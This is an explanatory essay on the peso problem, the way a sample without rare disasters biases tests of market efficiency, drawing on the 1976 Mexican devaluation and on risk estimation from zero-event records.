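# The peso problem: estimating risk from samples in which the disaster has not happened

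## The Mexican peso before 1976 and the test it failed

A peso problem is a difficulty in judging risk from past data. It arises when investors set prices with a rare, large event in mind, but the years a researcher later studies contain no such events, or too few. The investors then appear to have earned too much for the risk they took, and their forecasts appear to miss repeatedly in the same direction, though they may have made no mistake. The Philadelphia Fed (2000) explained in its *Business Review* that such extreme possibilities can "make financial markets look flawed, even if they are not".

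The name comes from the Mexican currency of the 1970s, but economists soon applied the idea to other markets. Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure*, looked for a peso problem in American interest rates between 1979 and 1982, and others have used the idea to explain why shares have returned so much more than government bills. The problem can arise whenever people judge a danger by a record in which it has not yet happened. AI is a recent example, since the public lists of AI incidents include many failures but no catastrophe.

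### A fixed price and a cheaper future

From April 1954 to August 1976 the Mexican government held the peso at 0.08 US dollars, or 12.5 pesos to the dollar. This was the spot rate, the price for immediate delivery. Traders could also agree on a forward rate, the price for delivery on a set later date. Banks made these agreements privately, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange offered a standard version, the futures contract. The differences between the two do not matter here.

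A year before delivery, peso futures traded below the spot rate, by 2.6 percent for the June 1975 contract and 2.7 percent for the June 1976 contract. This gap is called the forward discount. A trader who agreed in June 1974 to buy a million pesos a year later at the 2.6 percent discount promised to pay $77,920. In June 1975 the pesos were worth $80,000, as they had been since 1954, so the trader made $2,080. Buying the June 1976 contract a year ahead was also profitable.

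Savers could make much the same gain at a bank, because forward discounts and interest rates are linked. If a one-year dollar deposit pays 8 percent, someone with dollars could instead change them into pesos, deposit the pesos in Mexico, and immediately sell the proceeds forward for dollars at 2.6 percent below spot. This carries no exchange risk, so it should also return 8 percent. If it returned more, people would borrow dollars to do it until the gap closed. The Mexican deposit therefore has to pay about 10.9 percent, since 1.109 × 0.974 is 1.08, and the higher interest on peso deposits corresponds to the discount on peso futures. A saver who trusted the peg and skipped the forward sale kept the whole 10.9 percent, and the extra return seemed free of risk for as long as the peg held.

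On 31 August 1976 the government let the peso float, and it fell from 0.08 dollars to about 0.05. Pesos lost 37.5 percent of their dollar value. Accounts often give the figure as 46 percent, which is close to the change in the natural logarithm of the rate (ln(0.05/0.08) = −0.47). Economists like logarithmic changes because they can be added over time, but they overstate the fraction of money lost when a fall is large. A 46 percent loss would have left the peso near 0.043 dollars.

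### What the standard test looks for

An economist studying peso futures in, say, July 1976 had a well-established way to test whether the market was working well. If traders make good use of what they know and want no extra reward for risk, the forward rate should equal the spot rate they expect on the day of delivery. Their forecast error is then the actual spot rate on that day minus the forward rate.

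The test assumes rational expectations, meaning that forecasts use the true probabilities. Such forecasts can still be wrong, but their errors average zero over all the outcomes that could have occurred, and nobody could have predicted the errors from information available when the traders made their deal. Economists therefore collect a series of errors and check whether the average is close to zero, and whether anything known beforehand, such as the size of the discount or the previous error, helps to predict them.

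Any currency can fail the test for more than one reason. The economist David Hsieh, borrowing a definition from Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick, used the term "simple efficiency" for the claim being tested, which is that traders have rational expectations and require no risk premium. A risk premium is the extra expected return that investors require for bearing risk, as distinct from the extra return they happened to get. If people want compensation for holding pesos, the forward rate will be below the spot rate they expect, and the errors will average above zero even though everyone has the probabilities right.

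The test can also be run as a regression of the actual percentage change in the spot rate on the change that the forward rate implied. The slope should be one. Many economists were studying the forward rate as a forecast around 1980, including Hakkio (1980) in *Expectations and the Forward Exchange Rate*, and the results were poor even for currencies far larger than the peso. Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, reported slopes for the dollar from 1975 to 1985 of −2.19 against the yen, −1.78 against the German mark, −1.48 against the pound and −0.48 against the French franc. The estimates are rough, and only those for the yen and the pound are more than two standard errors from one. Still, all four have the wrong sign, which means that on average the dollar moved in the opposite direction to the one the forward rate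 implied.

The peso before August 1976 fails the test more clearly. Because the spot rate never moved, each year's forecast error equaled the discount, which was public twelve months in advance. Every error had the same sign. The regression slope was zero because the spot rate did not change, whatever the discount was. By the usual standards, traders kept wrongly expecting the peso to fall and did not learn from their errors.

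### Two outcomes

Lizondo (1983), in *Foreign exchange futures prices under fixed exchange rates*, gave the episode a formal model, which Obstfeld called elegant. Its core is an average of two outcomes. Either the peg holds and the spot rate stays at S0, or the government devalues and the rate drops to S1. If p is the probability of devaluation before the contract falls due, then

expected rate = (1 − p) × S0 + p × S1.

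For the peso, S0 is 0.08, S1 is 0.05, and a discount of 2.6 percent makes the futures price 0.07792. If that price is also the expected rate, then 0.03 × p must equal 0.00208, so p is 0.069, or about 7 percent a year. Dividing the discount by the percentage fall (2.6/37.5) gives the same answer more quickly.

A 7 percent annual risk of devaluation is plausible for a currency peg. If traders faced that risk every year, about four in five three-year samples would contain no devaluation, like the sample before August 1976, and in each of those an economist would find the traders biased. A trader who made the same million-peso bargain across August 1976 would have paid $77,920 for pesos worth $50,000. The loss of $27,920 is equal to the gains from about 13 calm years.

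A significance test does not guard against this problem, because it estimates uncertainty from the same calm sample. Imagine ten calm years in which the error averages 0.0021 dollars and varies from year to year by about 0.0002, because the discount changes a little. The standard error of the average is then about 0.00006, so the average lies more than thirty standard errors from zero, and the test overwhelmingly rejects a true average of zero. With a 7 percent chance each year of a fall to 0.05, though, the true spread of the yearly error is about 0.0076, and the standard error for ten years is about 0.0024. The average error is then less than one standard error from zero and is not statistically significant. The missing devaluation both biases the average and hides how uncertain it is. Hsieh found that conclusions about forward markets changed a great deal once the statistics allowed for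 errors whose spread varies, but no such correction could fix the peso test, because the larger spread cannot be estimated from a sample with no devaluation in it.

The 7 percent is probably less reliable than the arithmetic suggests, because the discount determines only the product of two unknowns, the probability of a fall and its size.

<!-- Editing slip in the paragraph above: its second sentence should read "Less than the tidy arithmetic suggests, because the discount fixes only the product of two unknowns, the probability of a fall and its size." -->

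The size of the fall, 37.5 percent, was known only in hindsight. Traders who expected a possible fall of only 20 percent would have needed to assign it a probability of 13 percent to justify the same discount, while a possible fall of 50 percent would have required only 5.2 percent. A risk premium would also lower the implied probability. If 0.6 of the 2.6 percentage points compensated traders for bearing risk, the probability implied by a fall to 0.05 would drop to 5.3 percent. The devaluation in August 1976 does not establish the probability either, since a single event is compatible with an annual risk of 3 percent or 15 percent.

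Lizondo's formula takes p as given, but Blanco (1986), in *The Term Structure of the Futures Exchange Rates*, tried to derive it from the state of Mexico's finances. In this model, the central bank defends the peg by selling foreign reserves and gives up when they fall to a critical level. Traders watch the growth of domestic credit, which drains the reserves, and work out the chance that the next shock will push reserves to that level. A six-month futures price is then a probability-weighted average over four possible histories: devaluation in both quarters, only the first, only the second, or neither.

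Blanco fitted the model to peso futures from 1973 to 1981. It accounted for between 90 and 95 percent of the variation in prices, though high figures are easy to reach with a series that jumps from one plateau to another, and the remaining errors were large just after devaluations. The estimated probability of devaluation peaked before the devaluations came. Around the middle of 1976, it climbed quickly towards one as the horizon lengthened to nine months. This supports the view that traders saw trouble coming. It also means that 7 percent is at best a figure for year-ahead contracts in the mid-1970s, not a constant of the peg. However, in an earlier version, which Blanco wrote with Peter Garber, the probabilities peaked during the devaluations. Blanco attributed this to how that version handled the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices in the two countries). The peaks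 moved after Blanco changed this, so they are weaker evidence than if the first version had produced them.

### Gold, the German mark and the origin of the name

Obstfeld credited Kenneth Rogoff with being the first to notice how the missing devaluation affects efficiency tests. In 1977, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rogoff wrote an unpublished manuscript on rational expectations in the foreign exchange market. He returned to the subject in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on expectations and exchange rate volatility* (1980). Obstfeld credited a paper about gold, however, with the first theoretical analysis of this type of problem.

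Salant and Henderson (1978), in *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*, started from a puzzle in the gold price between 1968 and 1974. The price rose much faster than the rate of interest for up to eight months at a time, then dropped sharply. Standard theory rules out the long climbs. If people can foresee that gold will outpace interest, they will borrow to buy it now and sell it later, which raises today's price until the opportunity is gone. Neither rising mining costs nor South Africa's control over supply can explain the pattern, because speculators would have traded the profit away in either case.

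The missing piece was the gold in government vaults, about 25 times the largest annual output of the world's mines. Governments sold almost none of it in those years, but they might have. Let α be the chance of a government auction in the next period, f the price if the auction takes place, P′ the price if it does not, and r the rate of interest. Owners who care only about expected profit will hold gold at today's price P when

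P × (1 + r) = α × f + (1 − α) × P′.

Since an auction would push the price down, P′ has to exceed P × (1 + r) to make up for it. Suppose interest is 3 percent, the chance of an auction is 10 percent, and an auction would leave gold at 70 percent of today's price. Then gold must rise by 6.7 percent in every period without an auction, more than twice the rate of interest, for its owners to break even. This is the same effect as the peso discount, and it needs no risk premium. Salant and Henderson noted that owners who disliked risk would require an even faster rise.

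Salant and Henderson had better evidence than the rise in the gold price. In August 1972 and again in July 1973, newspapers reported that officials were considering gold sales. The price fell both times, although no sale followed, and later passed its old high, as one would expect if owners had raised their estimate of α and then seen no sale. Salant and Henderson also answered the objection that the threat would have no such effect if everyone was sure the governments would sell soon enough, because the price would already reflect the sales. The price dropped steeply each time an auction was announced, so owners cannot have fully expected the sales.

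The phrase "peso problem" appeared in the title of a journal article in Krasker (1980), *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*. The quotation marks suggest that economists were already using it in conversation. Popular accounts credit it to Milton Friedman, who supposedly remarked on the gap between Mexican and American deposit rates in the early 1970s, but they cite no text in which he uses the term, so the attribution is unproven. The idea is older than the name. Lothian, Pownall and Koedijk (2013), in *I discovered the peso problem*, found an explanation of the same type in the work of the American economist Irving Fisher, who was also the first to propose that differences in interest rates should match expected changes in exchange rates.

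Krasker's own example was the forward market between the German mark and the pound during the hyperinflation that followed the First World War. Earlier researchers had concluded that this market was inefficient. Krasker argued that the usual tests can be invalid when there is a small probability of an event that would move the exchange rate a long way. He built an alternative test for the German data and reversed their conclusion.

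In a hyperinflation, the rare event is a favorable one, a monetary reform that stops the currency's collapse. Traders who thought a reform was possible would have predicted too small a fall in the mark for as long as none came. Cagan, in *Expectations in the German hyperinflation reconsidered*, found that the changes predicted by forward rates were indeed substantially too small, but attributed the bias to traders adapting only gradually to escalating inflation. Hope of a reform and slow learning produce much the same errors, so a run of one-sided errors is not enough by itself to tell which caused them.

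## What makes a peso problem, and what it is confused with

The Mexican peso before August 1976 met the three conditions for a peso problem: a rare, large change was possible, prices reflected that possibility, and the sample contained too few such changes, in this case none. The change need not be a devaluation, and could instead be a shift to slower growth or more volatile markets. *Peso Problems* (Evans, 1995) defined the problem more broadly, as one in which the distribution of future shocks to the economy could shift suddenly and rational forecasts allow for this. It traced the effects on asset prices and risk premiums as well as on forecast errors.

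If any one of the three is missing, the puzzle disappears or becomes a different one. For example, if traders gave the event no weight, their errors in calm years would average zero, and their forecasts would not look biased.

### The forecast error in a calm month

Suppose the market will be in one of two regimes next month. The average outcome is C in the calm regime and D in the regime where the peso event occurs. As in Lizondo's model, the rational forecast is the weighted average of the two, (1 − p) × C + p × D, where p is the probability of the event.

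If calm continues, the outcome is C plus an ordinary surprise, u, which averages zero. Subtracting the forecast gives

forecast error in a calm month = u + p × (C − D).

If the event occurs, the error is u − (1 − p) × (C − D), which is far larger than in a calm month and has the opposite sign. Weighted by their probabilities, 1 − p for calm months and p for the event, the errors offset exactly, so the forecast is unbiased. But a sample without the event contains only calm errors. Averaging them removes u but leaves p × (C − D), however many months the sample covers.

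The same term can make errors serially correlated, so that one error helps to predict the next. If p and the gap between C and D never change, the errors scatter evenly around a nonzero average. A researcher who measures them from zero, as the theory implies one should, will find that positive errors tend to follow positive errors. In practice the danger rises and falls over months, and months of high danger come in runs, so the errors are correlated even after the researcher subtracts their average.

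The bias disappears in a sample long enough to contain events at their true frequency. The serial correlation also disappears if each forecast comes due before traders make the next one, because they then know their last error and can use it. If forecasts overlap, the serial correlation remains however long the sample is. For example, when a researcher records a twelve-month forecast every month, one devaluation causes errors in about twelve forecasts in a row. Serial correlation in overlapping forecasts is therefore not evidence that a sample is too short.

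### Selling insurance for five years

Suppose a contract pays its owner 1 a month, but with a 1 percent chance each month of losing 99 instead. The average result is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99, which is zero. The two outcomes differ by 100, so p × (C − D) is 0.01 × 100, or 1. This equals the entire gain in a calm month, so all of that gain is compensation for a loss that has not yet happened.

The chance of sixty months without a loss is 0.99^60, or about 0.55. Suppose the monthly result also varies for ordinary reasons, with a standard deviation of 2. A researcher with such a loss-free sample will find an average gain of about 1, with a standard error of 2/√60, or 0.26. Dividing the average by its standard error gives a t-statistic of about 3.9. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above 2 as significant, so this worthless contract looks reliably profitable.

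As with the peso, the standard error does not reflect the risk of the rare loss, because that loss is not in the sample. The true monthly variance is 103, of which ordinary noise contributes 4. With the true variance, the standard error for sixty months would be 1.3, and an average gain of 1 would be unremarkable.

A longer record without a loss makes the mistake worse. Ten years without one, which has a 30 percent chance, would raise the t-statistic to about 5.5. But a five-year sample with exactly one loss has an average of −0.67 and a t-statistic of around −0.4. Across five-year samples, a test that should wrongly reject a true average of zero one time in twenty would do so more than half the time. The chance of a sample with no loss stays above 5 percent until the record is about 25 years long.

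Some trading strategies have a similar pattern of returns. *WARNING* (Lo and Mueller, 2010) discusses a simulated one that buys stocks that have lagged the market and sells those that have led it. It profits by taking the other side when others want to trade, and it loses when news pushes all stocks the same way. In August 2007 it lost about 25 percent in three days. If its returns were normally distributed with the same spread as in 2006, a loss of that size would be expected once every 6.4 billion years. The calculation mainly shows how calm 2006 was. It does not establish a peso problem, because nobody has shown that the strategy's earlier profits were fair compensation for such losses.

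### Obstfeld's model of a floating currency

Obstfeld showed that a peso problem can arise with a floating currency as well as a fixed one. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary announces that the dollar is too strong. Traders may reasonably expect looser monetary policy and a weaker dollar. If the policy does not follow, the dollar will be stronger than they forecast. To judge their forecasts fairly, a researcher would need many such episodes, including some in which looser policy did follow.

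In the model, s is the logarithm of the dollar price of foreign currency, so it rises when the dollar weakens. It depends on the money supply, M, also in logarithms, and on the change that traders expect:

s(t) = M(t) + λ × [expected s(t+1) − s(t)].

The coefficient λ measures how strongly an expected fall in the dollar weakens it today. Because each month's exchange rate depends on the rate expected for the next month, today's rate is a weighted average of all expected future money supplies.

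Obstfeld then gave the money supply two parts:

M(t) = m(t) + d(t) × μ(t).

The part m(t) is a random walk, which changes unpredictably from month to month. The switch d(t) is zero until policy changes, and each month it has probability π of becoming one permanently. If that happens, the money supply jumps by μ(t) and keeps the extra amount. Until then, μ shrinks on average to a fraction ρ of its previous value each month, though new shocks can raise it again. The shrinking represents traders taking a threatened policy less seriously the longer it goes without being adopted. Obstfeld assumed that the switch never occurs in the researcher's sample.

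Suppose π is 1 percent a month, μ is 0.20, ρ is 0.9 and λ is 14. The threat alone makes the dollar 1.0 percent weaker, and the forward rate implies that it will weaken by another 0.07 percent over the next month. That is the probability-weighted average of a 17 percent fall, which has a 1 percent chance, and a rise of about 0.10 percent, which has a 99 percent chance. The dollar rises in the second case because another month without the policy makes the threat smaller. In a calm month, the forward rate is therefore wrong by about 0.17 percent, which is the 1 percent probability times the gap of about 17 percent between the two outcomes. All these changes are logarithmic.

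The model's first result is apparent bias. As long as μ is positive, traders seem to keep overestimating the dollar's decline, and anyone could have predicted their errors from the forward premium, the percentage by which the forward price of foreign currency exceeds the spot price. The second result is that perfectly rational traders would, on average, appear to get the direction of the change wrong. In an event-free sample, a regression of the actual change on the change implied by the forward rate has a slope of −λ × (1 − ρ), or −1.4 in this example.

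The third result is that the variance of the errors depends on information traders already had. Uncertainty is greater before the policy switch than after it, and greater when the possible jump is large. Robert Cumby and Obstfeld had already found that squared errors in real forward markets varied with past information, and several other economists confirmed it. In a sample from this model without the event, the bias produces part of this pattern. A large forward premium comes with a large one-sided error, which looks like extra variability when squared.

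A slope of −1.4 is within the range that Obstfeld found for the dollar between 1975 and 1985. The match shows that negative slopes are compatible with rational forecasts, but it is weak evidence for the model, since suitable choices of λ and ρ can produce any negative slope. The regressions explained at most 3 percent of the variation in exchange rates. Obstfeld pointed out that this does not necessarily mean the market was failing, because unpredictable news may cause most of the movement.

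The probability π affects the expected change and the calm-month drift in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the formula for the slope. A researcher therefore cannot infer from the slope how likely traders thought the event was.

The size of the forward premium is more informative, and it counts somewhat against the model. In the example the premium is only about 0.9 percent a year. Raising it to 3.6 percent with the same possible jump would require π to be about 5 percent a month, which would leave only a 0.2 percent chance of a decade without the event. Keeping π at 1 percent would instead require a possible jump that more than doubled the money supply. A threat large enough to explain big premiums is hard to reconcile with ten years in which nothing happened. Obstfeld's data end in January 1985, shortly before the dollar began a long fall. Economists kept finding negative slopes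 in samples that included the fall, which suggests that it was not the missing event.

### When the change has already happened

Errors can also run in one direction because traders are slow to recognize a change that has already happened. Lewis (1989), in *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, studied the dollar in the early 1980s, when it was repeatedly stronger than forward rates had implied. Around the autumn of 1981, Americans began to hold more money than standard equations predicted. The Federal Reserve was limiting bank reserves and did not fully meet this extra demand, and the shortfall would have pushed the dollar up.

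Lewis assumed that traders used Bayes' rule to judge whether the demand for money had really changed. As new figures arrived, traders compared how well the old and new patterns of demand fitted them and revised the probability of each pattern. In one version of the calculation, the probability of the new pattern rose from 8 percent in December 1982 to 55 percent in February 1983, fell to 11 percent in April, and reached 97 percent in August. Until traders were convinced, they dismissed part of the rise in demand as temporary and underestimated its future growth, and both mistakes made them expect too weak a dollar.

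With cautious assumptions, learning explained an average error of 0.4 to 0.5 percent a month, roughly half the actual errors of 0.95 percent against the German mark and 1.08 percent against the pound. The result depends heavily on a coefficient equivalent to Obstfeld's λ. Lewis's cautious value was 0.8. A value of 14 raised the explained error to between 0.7 and 0.8 percent, and a value of around 25 would explain the whole error against the mark. Learning explains the timing of the errors less well than their average size. When Lewis assumed that traders also had to learn what the new pattern looked like, the predicted errors were not positively correlated with the actual errors against the mark.

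Lewis's traders and Obstfeld's both give weight to a regime absent from the sample, but for Lewis it is the old regime and for Obstfeld it is one that has not arrived. Errors due to learning should shrink as evidence accumulates, whereas a constant threat produces errors of the same size for as long as it lasts. Lewis noted that the errors in forward rates and surveys did not disappear over longer periods, and concluded that learning could not be the only explanation. But shrinking errors would not rule out a peso problem, since traders may also stop believing in a threat that never materializes.

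### Irrational forecasts and risk premiums

So far traders have known the true probability of the event. Suppose instead that they believe it is q when it is actually p. Their average error in a calm month is then q × (C − D), and their average error over all possible outcomes is (q − p) × (C − D). In a peso problem q equals p, so the long-run average is zero. If traders exaggerate the danger, q is greater than p and they are wrong on average. For a given q, the average error in an event-free sample is the same in both cases, because it does not depend on p.

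If the true chance of losing 99 on the insurance contract were 0.2 percent a month instead of 1 percent, the contract would be worth 0.8 a month to its owner, and buyers of the insurance would be badly overpaying. But sixty months without a loss would look the same in either case.

A risk premium creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the contract pays 1.5 in a calm month, with the original 1 percent chance of losing 99. Its owner now earns about 0.5 a month on average, which is the risk premium, the reward for bearing risk. An event-free sample would show 1.5, three times as much. The premium would remain in a sample of any length, but the other 1 would disappear once losses arrived at their normal rate. A market can therefore have both a risk premium and a peso problem, and a calm sample shows only their sum.

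Economists have disagreed about which explanation fits currencies. *On biases in the measurement of foreign exchange risk premiums* contrasts the view of Eugene Fama, who attributed the negative slopes to risk premiums, with that of Kenneth Froot and Richard Thaler, who argued that they require systematic forecast errors. Fama divided the forward premium into the expected change in the exchange rate, e, and a risk premium, r. If forecast errors are unrelated to the forward premium, then

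slope = [var(e) + cov(e, r)] / var(e + r).

The slope can be negative only if e and r move in opposite directions and their covariance is larger in size than the variance of e. This requires r, the compensation investors demand, to vary more than e, their forecast, and a risk premium is unlikely to vary that much. But the argument fails in a sample without the event, because forecast errors there are correlated with the forward premium. In Obstfeld's example, traders require no risk premium and the slope is still negative.

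Surveys can help test whether a risk premium explains the errors in forward rates, because a person's stated forecast should not include a reward for risk. Lewis cited work by Jeffrey Frankel and Froot showing that surveyed traders also underestimated the dollar in the early 1980s, generally by more than forward rates did, so a risk premium is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Surveys are much less useful for separating a peso problem from irrationality, since a rational forecaster who allows for a rare event will also keep erring in the same direction until it happens.

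Variables that change direction often provide better evidence of whether forecast errors are real mistakes. According to *The Role of Beliefs in Asset Prices*, forecasters make systematic and predictable errors about interest rates, in a pattern similar to their errors about exchange rates. Interest rates rise and fall every few years, so an event missing from the sample is a less convincing explanation for these errors. This favors the view that at least some of the errors in currency markets are real mistakes.

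### Black swans and Taleb's complaint

A peso problem is different from a black swan, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader who popularized the term "black swan", described it in *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (2004) as an event outside normal expectations and "by definition a surprise". A peso event may be a shock on the day it happens, but investors have already allowed for the possibility.

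A peso problem and a black swan leave opposite evidence in a calm sample. If nobody had imagined the loss of 99, q would be zero, and competition among sellers would have driven the monthly payment down to nothing. Sixty calm months would then show an average gain near zero, and the market would pass the usual tests until the loss arrived. In a peso problem, the market fails those tests because sellers charge for a loss that they know could happen but that isn't in the sample.

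The main difference between a peso problem and a black swan is therefore who knows the probability. In a peso problem the traders are assumed to know it, though the researcher lacks the data to check, while in a black swan nobody does. Taleb told the US Congress in 2011, in a *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office of Financial Research*, that the risks of black swans cannot be measured, and that the rarer an event is, the harder its probability is to compute. Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* describes a similar division by the World Bank between risks with a known distribution and those for which people don't know whether a distribution exists. A peso event is the first kind of risk for the traders, but not for the researcher.

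This kind of ignorance depends partly on the choice of model. *A few statistical principles for data science* (2021) notes that black swans were unpredictable to Europeans whose model gave them zero probability. Under Bayes' rule, indirect evidence can raise a small positive probability but never a probability of zero. Ignorance also depends on the observer. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gave the example of a turkey's slaughter, which is a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. Similarly, the peso's fall in 1976 could have been a black swan for an economist who had looked only at the spot rate, though futures traders had priced it for years.

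An outsider may also know more than the market. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that large financial crashes are not black swans, because herding and borrowing build up beforehand in ways that researchers can detect. Its author's group issued warnings before the 2006 peak in American house prices and before major falls in Chinese shares. If the warnings reflected real knowledge, the researchers had a better estimate of p than the traders, which reverses the usual peso problem. But the successful warnings are weak evidence of such knowledge unless we also know how many false alarms the group issued.

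Taleb has complained that economists use the phrase "peso problem" to acknowledge extreme events and then leave them out of their analysis. The only exceptions he allowed were models with sudden random jumps, which researchers cannot fit until the jumps have happened. In a footnote, he wrote that the peso problem was the discovery of an outlier in the money supply, and that the phrase later became a name for outliers and unexplained behavior in general.

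The footnote is wrong about the history, because the difficulty with the Mexican peso was that the sample contained no outlier. Taleb also said that a passage by Lo and Mueller confused peso problems with black swans, but the passage does not mention peso problems. Lo and Mueller were objecting to the idea that rare events cannot be analyzed, and noted that astronomers can predict some types of solar eclipse very accurately even though they occur only 49 times in 10,000 years. The example applies less well to currencies, because exchange rates can change in response to forecasts.

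Obstfeld built a model around the event, and so did Lizondo and Blanco, so the charge that economists leave it out is also too broad. But Taleb is right that such models are hard to estimate before the event. Economists could not use the peso discount to separate the event's probability from its size, and the slope in Obstfeld's model does not depend on the probability. Even a record that includes some events may be too short to estimate the probability precisely. Lo and Mueller calculated that for an event with a true probability of 2 percent a year, a century of data leaves a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

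This makes it easy to blame a peso problem for any test that a market fails. Taleb recalled the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot insisting that random jumps can fit anything. Speculative bubbles, in which prices rise only because people expect them to, pose a related difficulty. Obstfeld, citing work by Robert Flood and Peter Garber, noted that a bubble can look exactly like a reasonable expectation of a future policy change. A peso explanation is therefore persuasive only when there is separate evidence that traders had a particular event in mind. For example, gold prices fell when newspapers reported possible government sales.

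A more serious difficulty is that a sample can contain several crashes and still have a peso problem, if it lacks one as large as the worst that traders feared. The formula for the calm-month error uses a single size for the event, so a handful of events would largely correct the sample, but real market shocks vary enormously in size. Taleb raised each daily price change to the fourth power, which gives great weight to extremes, and measured the largest one's share of the total. For about 10,000 days of normally distributed changes, the share should be around 0.8 percent. For the S&P 500 index of American shares, over 56 years ending in 2008, it was 79 percent, because of the crash of October 1987. For silver it was 94 percent over 46 years.

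## What a record with no disasters says about their probability

A surgeon who has never lost a patient and an airline that has never had a fatal crash also have event-free samples, but there are no prices from which to infer what other people expect. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discussed how to estimate a risk when the numerator of the observed frequency is zero. Zero is rarely a sensible estimate, because the event may still be possible.

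### The rule of three

Suppose the event has the same probability, p, every year, and one year's outcome does not affect another's. Each year is calm with probability 1 − p, so the chance of n calm years in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

If the annual probability of a disaster is 1 percent, the chance of 50 calm years in a row is 61 percent. At 5 percent a year the chance is about 8 percent, and at 10 percent it is about one in 200. Fifty calm years are therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but they are quite likely if the risk is 1 percent.

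Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that would have given the calm record only a 5 percent chance. For 50 years, solving (1 − p)^50 = 0.05 gives a bound of 5.8 percent a year. For a record of n years, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or complication. They gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients. With only ten, it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

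The peso's peg lasted about 22 years, which puts an upper bound of 12.7 percent a year on the risk of devaluation. The futures discount implied a risk of about 7 percent, and at that risk the chance of 22 years without a devaluation is about one in five. An economist looking only at the spot rate would have had no good reason to call the traders too pessimistic.

The 95 percent describes the method, which gives a bound below the true value at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that p is below 5.8 percent. The bound is also a poor input to further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. For example, suppose that none of ten independent hazards has occurred in 50 years. Combining their separate bounds of 5.8 percent gives a 45 percent annual chance that at least one will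 occur. But applying the rule directly to that combined event gives 5.8 percent, because it has not occurred in those 50 years either.

### How much the prior decides

Someone who wants a probability for next year, and not only a bound, needs a prior, which is a set of beliefs about p from before the record began. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data. A convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, has two parameters, a and b. They work as if the person had already seen a events in a + b years. After n more years without an event, the average value of p is

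a / (a + b + n).

The record adds n to the bottom of this fraction and nothing to the top. With a and b both equal to 1, the prior is uniform, meaning every value of p from zero to one is equally likely at the start. After 50 calm years the average is 1/52, or 1.9 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for assuming as little as possible, sets both parameters to 0.5 and gives 1.0 percent. A longer record lowers both estimates, but even after a million calm years the uniform prior gives twice the risk that the Jeffreys prior does.

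Winkler and colleagues concluded that beta priors with equal parameters a and b are not really neutral when no event has occurred. Making a and b smaller can bring the estimate of the event's probability, p, arbitrarily close to zero. These priors also give a 50 percent chance that p is above one half, which is absurd for most rare events. They recommended basing the prior on what people actually know.

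Winkler and colleagues adapt an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with an average of 0.15 percent, the old agent's risk, and a 95 percent chance that the new risk was below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average fell to 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the risk was below 0.11 percent.

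The lower figures come mostly from the prior. To fit both judgments, a has to be 0.042, which implies an even chance that the new agent's risk is below about two in a billion. Few radiologists would have said so if asked. Informed priors are probably still better than uniform ones here, but two judgments that sound reasonable can imply a third that nobody holds, and data from 167 patients are too few to correct it.

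A deliberately pessimistic estimate can also mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder she tested positive for affects about one baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-alarm rate gives a chance below 2 percent that she had the disorder. Using one in 14,000, the average from an informed prior, raises that chance to 5.3 percent. The pessimistic false-alarm rate therefore led to a lower estimate of the baby's risk.

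Suppose p, the chance of a disaster each year, is either 2 percent or 0.1 percent. Fifty calm years have a 36 percent chance at the higher risk and a 95 percent chance at the lower, so they are only 2.6 times as likely at the lower risk. Someone who initially considered the two values equally likely would now give the lower one a 72 percent chance. It would take about 156 calm years for the record to be 20 times as likely at the lower risk, and a single disaster would cancel that evidence, because a disaster in any given year is 20 times as likely at the higher risk.

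### A bound on frequency is not a bound on loss

An upper bound on p limits the average yearly loss only if the size of the loss is also limited. If every disaster caused a loss of 10, for example, a 5.8 percent chance of disaster each year would mean an average loss of 0.58 a year. A record with no disasters contains no information about how large the loss would be, so it cannot limit the average loss on its own.

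Even a record that contains some disasters may not be enough to estimate the average loss. Suppose losses are heavy-tailed: the smallest is 1, and the chance that a loss exceeds x is x^−1.1. The average loss is then 11. Only one loss in 2,000 exceeds 1,000, but those losses account for half of the average, and a record of 100 losses has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them. If the chance were x^−1.01 instead, the average would be 101, and it would take a very large sample to tell the two cases apart.

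In *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* (2007), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this kind of uncertainty could explain the equity premium, the extra average return on shares over government bills. Standard models assume that yearly consumption growth follows a normal distribution, and they treat the average and variance estimated from past data as the true values, which investors do not know. Once investors average over all the values that the data allow, the normal distribution becomes a Student-t distribution, which has thicker tails. After 50 observations, a fall of five standard deviations is about 16 times as likely as under the normal distribution, and a fall of ten is nearly 20 billion times as likely, although still extremely rare.

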